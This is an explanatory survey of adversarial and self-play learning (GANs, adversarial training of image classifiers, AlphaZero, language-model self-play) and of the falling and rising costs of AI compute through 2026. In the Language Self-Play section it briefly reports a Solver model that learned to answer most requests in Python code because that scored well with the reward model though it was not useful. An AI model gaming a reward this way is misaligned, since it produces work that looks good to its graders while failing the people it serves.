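Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, usually shortened to GAN. A generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). A discriminator, D, receives a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. Both train on one formula:

min over G, max over D: V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

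E is the average over real pictures x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. If D gives every real picture a probability of 0.9 and every fake 0.1, V is −0.21. If D can't tell them apart and always outputs 0.5, V is −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x)),

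where the two p's are how common a picture is among the real ones and among the fakes. A kind of picture that is three times as common among the real ones gets 0.75. The generator can push V no lower than −1.39, which it reaches only when the fakes have exactly the same distribution as the real pictures.

In practice the two networks take turns, with one gradient step each. Backpropagation runs through the discriminator into the generator, so the generator receives a slope for every pixel of its picture, which is much more guidance than the single score in RL. These slopes can still shrink early in training, when the discriminator easily spots the fakes. If it gives a fake a 1% probability of being real, the slope at its last unit, before the conversion to a probability, is only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which raises that slope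 to 0.99.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) proved that the distribution of the generator's samples converges to the real distribution, provided that the discriminator reaches its best setting at every step. The proof assumes that training can change the generator and discriminator directly as functions. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that real training changes the weights of networks instead, so the guarantee does not apply. In one common failure, the generator produces nearly the same picture whatever random numbers it receives.

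### BigGAN and the move to diffusion

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) at DeepMind ran the largest test of whether more computing would help. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, they trained their BigGAN models on 128 to 512 cores of Google's TPU processors and measured image quality with two scores based on an image classifier. The Inception Score rises when the classifier recognises the pictures confidently and they cover many categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) falls as the statistics of fake and real pictures get closer.

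| Model, 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet pictures | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 52.5 | 18.65 |
| Same network, 8 times as many pictures per step | 76.9 | 12.39 |
| Layers also 50% wider | 93.0 | 9.54 |
| Best BigGAN | 166.5 | 7.4 |

Real photographs score 233 on the first measure. Much of the early gain came from larger batches and wider layers, without a new idea about adversarial learning. BigGAN used ImageNet's human labels, because both networks received the category of each picture.

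Training also became less stable at scale. The original network ran for a million steps without collapsing, but the version with large batches collapsed after 732,000 and the wider one after about 295,000. Brock and colleagues had to report scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse. Penalizing the discriminator's gradients prevented collapse, but at the strength usually recommended, the penalty cut the Inception Score by 45%. They concluded that the instability came from the interaction between the generator and the discriminator, and not from either one alone.

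Diffusion models avoid training two networks against each other. Developers add random noise to real pictures and train one network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Because the added noise is known, training uses an ordinary prediction error, and there is no opponent to keep in balance. In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI reached an FID of 2.97 on 128×128 ImageNet pictures, compared with 6.02 for an improved BigGAN (lower is better). DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which helped make image generation popular in 2022, both use diffusion.

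Switching from GANs to diffusion models increased the computation needed to generate an image, because a GAN uses a single pass and a diffusion model may need dozens of passes. Developers have since used adversarial training, with a discriminator, to produce diffusion models that need only a few passes.

### Training on inputs altered to cause errors

An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice, a weakness that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. The effects of these small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If a unit has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for each number, and the attacker shifts each one by 8/255 (about 0.031) of its range in the harmful direction, the unit's sum moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 = 0.96. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the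 sum by about 0.02.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence into a single formula:

min over θ: E[ max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the error. S is the set of permitted alterations δ, such as those that change each number in x by at most 8/255. The inner part finds the alteration that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

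Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Backpropagation can continue past the first layer to the input, giving the slope of the error for each pixel. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls any excessive change back to the limit, and repeats. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for several pictures, it always ended at a similar error. This is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD comes close to the worst case for attacks that follow slopes.

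Each step of the attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and updating the weights needs one more of each. Training with a 7-step attack therefore takes eight passes in each direction per update, while ordinary training takes one. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports 80 million backward passes for a training run with a 7-step attack and 20 million for one with a single-step attack, which matches the expected ratio of eight to two.

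### Cheaper attacks

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed nearly all of the extra computation. One backward pass can supply the slopes for both the weights and the pixels, so their method updates both at once. It trains on the same batch eight times in a row so that the alteration can build up, and goes through the dataset an eighth as often to compensate. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

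| Training | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 780 minutes |
| 7-step attack | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 minutes |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 minutes |

Adversarial training with a 7-step attack took 6.9 times as long as standard training, rather than the 8 times expected from seven attack steps and one weight update. Some saving is possible because an attack step can skip computing the gradients for the weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic. On ImageNet, earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training, while the "free" method took two days on four GPUs.

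*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a single-step attack, which researchers had dismissed as too weak, works for adversarial training if it starts from a random alteration of the picture instead of the unaltered picture. Wong, Rice and Kolter used it to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% accuracy under attack in 6 minutes, compared with 80 hours for the original 7-step method.

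Most of that reduction came from general improvements, such as 16-bit arithmetic and a better schedule of step sizes, rather than from the change of attack. When Wong and colleagues gave the 7-step method the same improvements, it took 69 minutes, while the single-step method took 12, making the single-step method about six times faster. The 7-step method still gave better protection, at 50.7% compared with 46.1%.

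The single-step method can fail without warning. With a larger step, the network scored 86% on normal pictures and 0% against PGD, because it had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, and *SORA* (2026) still uses the single-step method as a baseline when testing whether newer methods avoid this failure.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

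In self-play, a learner's opponent improves as the learner does. DeepMind used self-play to train AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but first trained a network to predict the moves in about 160,000 human games. That network then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that programs had to learn to judge Go positions because nobody had found good hand-written rules for doing so. DeepMind trained another network to predict the winner from positions in 30 million further self-play games.

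AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games. One network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first term brings the estimate closer to the actual result. The second brings the network's initial prediction closer to the search's result, so the next search starts from a better prediction.

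AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

| System | Human games | Self-play games | Processors and training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 160,000 | About 31 million | 50 GPUs, about 4 weeks |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | None | 4.9 million | 64 GPUs to update the network, plus those playing the games; 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | None | 29 million | 40 days |
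| AlphaZero, chess | None | 44 million | 5,000 TPUs to play, 64 to update the network; 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | None | 24 million | The same; 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | 21 million | The same; 34 hours |

AlphaGo Zero replaced human games with more computation and a better algorithm to use it. Its short run used fewer self-play games than AlphaGo and still produced a program that won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. However, each game took far more computation. AlphaGo's self-play games used no search, so at 200 moves each they needed about 6 billion network evaluations in total. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 evaluations per move, so its 4.9 million games needed about 1.6 trillion.

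The nine-hour training time for chess also depended on how many chips DeepMind had. The 5,000 chips that played the games did 45,000 chip-hours of work, which would have taken a single chip about five years.

Once trained, AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than its rivals. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. People still supplied the rules, which let a program determine the result of every game exactly and with almost no computation, and few tasks outside games have results that can be checked this way.

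### Language models that set their own tasks

A computer can check the answer to a programming task by running the code. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both write programming tasks and solve them. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to establish the right answer and to check the model's.

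The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The task-setter receives 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore gives the task-setter a reward of 0.875.

Self-play raised the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although all the training tasks were about code. Its combined average of 50.4 exceeded the 48.6 of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Some models trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, at up to 45.8. On a Llama model, self-play added 3.2 points and training on human-selected problems added 4.5.

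The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the researchers wrote the instructions, chose the three kinds of task and supplied one trivial program as a starting example.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried the idea on general requests, for which no program can check the answer. A separate reward model, trained to imitate preferences, scores each response. One language model plays a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them:

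min over Challenger, max over Solver: E[R(q, a)]

R is the score for the Solver's answer a to the Challenger's request q. The Challenger gets a higher reward when this score is low. After 1,000 rounds, the Challenger was generating requests for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank.

In some experiments the game degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which scored well but wasn't useful. Kuba and colleagues then added a score for the quality of the whole exchange to both players' rewards, and found that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

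They compared the trained models with the original model. The original would win about a third of comparisons against itself, with another third tied. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6%, about the same as the 40.9% from RL on Alpaca. Alpaca is an existing dataset of requests that an OpenAI model generated from a small set of human-written examples. When they started from the RL-trained model, self-play with the quality score raised the rate to 43.1%, while the purely competitive version lowered it to 40.0%.

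### Pre-training with no data

Both of those systems start from a pre-trained model. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, published in September, started from random weights. Their two networks have the same design, and each round has three steps:

1. The generator writes short programs in a very simple language. Every string of symbols is a valid program, so none can fail through a syntax error.
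2. A computer runs the programs, and each outputs a sequence of bytes.
3. The learner trains to predict the next byte of each sequence, and the generator trains by RL on a reward for each program.

The hard part was designing the generator's reward. The researchers based it on a comparison between two directions: the change in the learner's weights that a new sequence would produce, and the change that has taken place over the second half of training so far. Rewarding the generator for sequences that are difficult to predict would have favoured random bytes, which are as difficult to predict as possible and teach the learner nothing.

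Suppose the learner has two weights, which have recently moved by 0.3 and −0.1. A sequence that would change the weights in the direction (2, −1) scores 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.7. One that would change them in the direction (1, 3) scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A sequence that the learner already predicts well would change the weights very little, so it scores almost 0. The real formula scales each weight separately and uses the absolute value of the total.

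Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, pictures, sound, music, code and DNA, none of which had been used to adjust its weights. The error followed a power law in compute, C:

L = E + A / C^α

For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the compute removed about a quarter of the error above the floor, E. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. α measures only the rate of improvement, and the learners' errors remained high. A learner with 1 million parameters needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 8 for random guessing and less than 1 for good language models.

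The generator contributed to the improvement. With random programs, the figure was 7.75 bits. Within 512 rounds, the generator also found programs that output Fibonacci-like and geometric sequences, whereas 164 million random programs included none.

No natural data entered the "zero data" training, but the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by measuring error on real text and DNA. They also chose the reward themselves, after trying several at small scale. The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in larger ones. This training cannot teach a model facts about the world, such as the capital of France, because the programs contain none.

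### When is a partner an adversary?

AlphaZero is an example of both reinforcement learning (RL), because it learns from the results of its own moves, and adversarial learning, because its opponent improves along with it. "Reinforcement" describes the training signal, while "adversarial" describes the source of the difficulty. DQN learned Atari games by RL without a learning opponent, whereas a GAN's generator trains against a discriminator that also learns, but receives gradients from it instead of a score. AlphaZero's success is therefore a single piece of evidence that can support claims about either kind of learning.

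Task-setters are harder to classify. Their designers always intend the solver to improve, but a GAN's designers also intend the discriminator to improve the generator, so intent doesn't determine whether a task-setter is adversarial. A better test is whether the task-setter's reward rises when the solver does worse. In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), one model writes questions about real documents, answers them and checks the answers. The questioner gets the highest reward when half the answers are right. The table shows the reward a task-setter would get under each rule if all tasks were marked pass or fail.

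| Solver's success rate | Competitive Language Self-Play | Absolute Zero | SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.08 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 87.5% | −0.875 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The Challenger in the competitive version of Language Self-Play is an adversary by this test, because it does best when the Solver fails completely. Absolute Zero's task-setter is an adversary only until the task becomes impossible, at which point it gets no reward. SPELL's questioner is rewarded for making easy questions harder and very hard ones easier, which is closer to what a teacher does. In zero-data pre-training, the generator's reward doesn't depend on the learner's failure. That system is self-play, but calling it adversarial would stretch the word to cover any partner that chooses the training material.

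## What it means to say that learning became cheap and widespread

Self-play makes learning cheaper by removing the need for human examples, but more expensive by requiring more computation. AlphaZero, for example, used 5,000 chips to generate its games.

Whether learning became cheap depends on which of four prices is meant, because they have moved in different directions. The price per operation is the cost of a FLOP on bought or rented hardware. The price of a fixed result is the cost of reaching a standard that an earlier model reached. The price of the leading run is what a company pays to train the most capable model of its day. The price of use is the cost of running trained models.

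### The price per operation

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated 5 November) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the price of an operation falls by about a third each year. The gains are uneven, coming when buyers move to a new generation of chips. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to account for most spending.

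Over a longer period, how far the price of computation fell depends on the number format and the chip. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2023, about 60 times the launch price of the GTX 580 from 2010. Its 16-bit arithmetic is 626 times as fast as the GTX 580's 32-bit arithmetic, so a dollar bought about ten times the speed. In 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is only 42 times as fast, so a dollar bought less speed than in 2010. Part of the reason is the high profit margin on data-centre chips. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card launched in 2022 at $1,599, provides about 16 times as much 32-bit speed per dollar as the GTX 580.

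### The price of matching an old model

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is a convenient standard because people keep training models to match it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has done so several times and published the time and cost.

| Date | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI's original) | 32 of Google's TPU chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
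| January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2 hours | $48 |

Karpathy estimated the first figure from the 2019 rental price of the chips. From 2019 to January 2026 the cost fell about 590-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The 2024 and 2026 runs used the same kind of chip at a similar rent, so nearly all of the fall in cost between them came from better software, training methods and data. The series is approximate, because Karpathy judged the 2024 model on one test and the later ones on their average score across 22 tests.

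It also leaves out some costs that other people bore. The 2024 and January 2026 runs used web text selected for its educational value by a program trained on ratings from a language model far better than GPT-2. Nobody could have bought such data in 2019. Reproducing a known result is cheaper partly because other people have already paid for the first attempt and the research done since.

### The same answer for less, and a larger bill

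Using a model has become cheaper even faster, provided that the quality of the answers stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run language models on standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model read and wrote by the lowest price on the market, then fitted the formula

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

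The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), accounts for a further point being harder to gain near 100% than near 50%. β₂ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price for models with the same score. If β₂ were −2, the price would fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, every year.

Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The fall was little more than half as fast when the researchers included every model. It also varied greatly with the level of ability: on the science questions, the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. For software engineering, only 21 prices were available, too few to establish that the price had fallen at all.

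Some of the fall in prices came from competition rather than technology. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. Prices fell somewhat faster for models that only their owners can run. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in price per year to better algorithms.

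Yet the total cost of running the tests stayed level or rose. Newer models are often larger and write much longer chains of reasoning, and running one software engineering test on some of them cost thousands of dollars. A company that always wants the best model may therefore spend more even as the price of last year's performance falls sharply. Cost also depends heavily on the choice of model. In September 2026, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* put the cost of a task on the cheapest suitable open-weight model at about a fifth of the cost on a comparable closed one. Ornn sells data on computing prices, and its comparison covers 19 models.

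### The leading run

Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which comes to a factor of about 10,000 in all. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing one by the other gives the growth that larger budgets do not explain:

5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43

A dollar therefore bought about 43% more training compute each year, which is close to the 49% for chips. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give the fairest way to divide the credit between them:

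ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 1.253 / 1.609 = 0.78

Nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute came from spending more money and a little over one-fifth from cheaper computation. Using the 49% figure instead raises the share from cheaper computation to ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.25, which leaves three-quarters for spending. The split is rough because the compute trend begins in 2020, the chip trend begins in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no starting year for the cost trend. Even so, no plausible adjustment would make cheaper chips the larger part.

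If budgets had stayed flat, the same 43% annual gain would have increased training compute about eightfold since 2020, instead of 10,000-fold. The extra money bought more chips and kept them running for longer.

### Most research computing goes into experiments

The cost of a training run normally means the final one, which produces the released model. Before it, a company tries out ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how the money divides at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. For the final runs, Denain and Wu used

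cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

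The estimates have wide error bars. The estimate for one of MiniMax's video models runs from $5 million to $51 million, and without that family of models the company's share would be about 12%. The figures also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Treating the cost of a model's final training run as its total cost can be seriously misleading. DeepSeek estimated that training V3, the base model for R1, cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. Much of the press treated this as the cost of catching up with American companies, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

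A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for others or train on their models' output. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from the three companies.

### The shortage of 2026

The price per operation can also go up. Most developers rent their chips, and the rent depends on supply and demand as well as on technology. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rents. The table shows the range of rents for the middle half of one-year contracts.

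| Period | Rent per H100 per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the range rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, its level in the spring of 2024. At those rents, the 3.5 days an H100 takes to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would have cost $143 in October and $198 in March. Older chips normally lose value when better ones arrive, and most of the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling.

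SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the reversal mainly to demand. Programming agents, which work through many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot, became popular very quickly, as did open-weight models and image and video generators. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis sells this price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits when the market is active. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also reports that rents rose about 30% during the year.

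Higher memory prices made the shortage worse. Memory prices rose 80 to 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research reported in GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). A 64-gigabyte server module went from $450 to more than $900. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some rental companies delayed or cancelled purchases, which kept chips off the market. Deloitte (2026) expected memory for AI servers to cost four times as much by the end of the year. Memory was by then about a quarter of the parts cost of a high-end AI server rack, so doubling its price again would add about 25% to that cost. These increases broke sharply with the decades of falling storage prices that had made it affordable to fill the early datasets.

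The shortage lasted into the autumn. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of rental companies dated 23 September, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero." *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53, well above what customers were paying. Neither price is for a one-year contract, so they can't be added to the table above, but neither suggests that rents were returning to their 2025 levels.

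Then the market loosened. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described excess supply that had appeared within weeks. Brokers told the same outlet, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some startups had spare servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, adds that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30%, that Anthropic was handing chips back, and that new American limits on Chinese access might free more. A few weeks of such reports do not establish a trend, but they suggest that rents had risen more because of a temporary mismatch between orders and deliveries than because of a lasting rise in the cost of computing. Deloitte, however, expected little new supply of memory before 2029 or 2030.

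These rents are consistent with the figure of 49% a year, which measures how much more a dollar buys as buyers move to newer chips. The rents track a single chip from 2022. In early 2026, operations became cheaper for developers who could buy Blackwell chips, but not for those who had to renew leases on H100s.

### Using, running and training a model

"Widespread" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to using models or to training them. More than a billion people use AI. Microsoft estimated that about one person in six used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025, including 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones. Nearly all of these users relied on a model that somebody else had trained and was running in a data centre.

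Running a model at home takes a good graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model able to run on a single gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on the benchmarks used for such comparisons.

Training a model at home is much harder than running one, mainly because it takes more memory. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and somewhat fewer in practice. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the same card can train a model with at most 2 billion parameters. Its owner can still adapt a larger model by training only a small number of added weights. Karpathy's runs show that anyone with $50 can also rent the hardware to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch.

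The leading runs use far more computing and money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If the $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $6 billion in 2026. That figure is only an extrapolation, but it would fit easily within the budget. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Training a model the size of GPT-3 would take one H100 25 years. In principle, Colossus 2 could do the same arithmetic in about nine minutes.

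The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, biology, robotics and other uses. Z.ai and MiniMax trained well-known models on research budgets 23 and 35 times smaller than OpenAI's. Deep learning seems widespread as a technique, and its products even more so. But perhaps only half a dozen organisations now train frontier models, and the cost of joining them rises every year.

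### How long the growth can last

Epoch AI writes alongside its running estimates that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". In its article from May, it is less confident and explains more of its reasoning.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. If the two companies together have 20% of the total and these rates hold, their share will grow by a third each year and reach 80% within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than the supply of chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. It was already spending at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030.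 Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

The supply of chips looks tighter in the November figures. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in a leading training run grows fivefold each year and the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply doubles every year, so a share of 2% would become 32% in four years.

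Electricity is a similar constraint. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that tripled every year for another three years, it would reach about 51 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of average electricity demand in the United States. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which implies somewhat slower growth. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and a memory factory takes three to five, so decisions made in 2026 largely determine what will be available in 2028.

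Money could run short before any of these. Investors have to expect someone to pay for the capacity, as the unsold servers of November illustrate, and large technology companies were already putting most of their operating profits into it. A slowdown in spending would make progress much slower but would not stop it, since existing chips would keep working and new ones would keep improving. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months if training budgets grow as they have since 2020, but would take nearly six years if budgets stayed flat and chips improved by 49% a year.

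## Whether hardware and software progress caused the shift

Deep, reinforcement and adversarial learning spread as computing became cheaper. The argument that cheaper computing caused this has four premises:

1. The core methods existed long before they overtook older ones.
2. Cost was what held them back.
3. The cost fell.
4. The methods overtook the older ones when it did.

The premises hold better for some methods than for others, and the claim that cost was the obstacle is the most disputed.

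### How old the methods are

Backpropagation dates from the 1960s and 1970s. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates convolutional networks to 1982 and their first combination with backpropagation to 1989, 23 years before AlexNet. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) traces self-play to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959.

Adversarial networks fit this explanation less well. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described two networks with opposed goals. One predicted the results of the other's actions, and the other earned a reward when those predictions failed. He regards GANs as a special case of this idea, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees. Either way, the GAN formula dates from 2014, when deep learning researchers already used GPUs routinely, so the price of chips had not delayed it.

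The answer therefore depends on how precisely one describes a method. Backpropagation, convolution and self-play existed by 1990, but dropout, the transformer and diffusion models came later.

### TD-Gammon succeeded on little computing

TD-Gammon is hard to explain if the cost of computing held reinforcement learning back. Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote this backgammon program, whose neural network learned to estimate the outcome of each position by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an early version that received only the number of pieces at each point on the board. With 40 hidden units and 200,000 games of self-play, it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games using hand-designed features.

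A network of this size has about 8,000 weights, so judging one position takes about 16,000 FLOP. A typical game lasts about 55 turns, with about 20 legal moves to judge at each. Choosing the moves for all the games therefore took roughly

200,000 × 55 × 20 × 16,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP.

Adjusting the weights would bring the total to about 5 × 10¹² FLOP. One of AlexNet's graphics cards could do that in about three seconds at full speed, and a workstation running at 10 million FLOP a second would need about six days.

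TD-Gammon became famous after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features. In 1991 it lost to three leading players by only 13 points over 51 games. A later version, with more training and a short search, lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

Backgammon was unusually easy to learn this way. Pollack and Blair trained a similar network without backpropagation or Tesauro's learning rule. They made small random changes to the weights, played the changed network against the original, and moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the changed version's if the changed version won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair concluded that Tesauro's learning rule helped but was not essential, and that much of the success came from self-play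 and the nature of backgammon.

Tesauro had already suggested why backgammon suits reinforcement learning. The dice take players into a wide variety of positions, and even random play eventually produces a winner. A simple rule such as "exposed pieces are bad" already beats a typical beginner, which gives the network a good starting point. Tesauro expected simple rules to be much less useful in chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero's short training run later used about 1.6 trillion evaluations of a far larger network, more than 7,000 times as many evaluations as this version of TD-Gammon. Computing requirements held reinforcement learning back only on problems that needed far more practice than backgammon.

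### The case for ideas

For neural networks in general, Hooker attributes most of the delay to unsuitable hardware. Most of the specialised machines built in the 1980s and 1990s suited the logic programs then popular in AI. Chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for further development. Common AI programming languages also suited logic programs better. Students learned LISP and Prolog, which were awkward for neural networks, and better alternatives became common only in the 2000s.

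The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an even stronger claim in 2018, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). He argued that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly come close to the state of the art within three years if they had 2017's hardware, data and ordinary software. On this view, good ideas follow quickly once these resources are available.

The best counterexample is the transformer, the network design that Google introduced in 2017 and that GPT-3 uses. The leading design for language before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the tokens so far. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones, so a chip can process all the tokens of a training text together.

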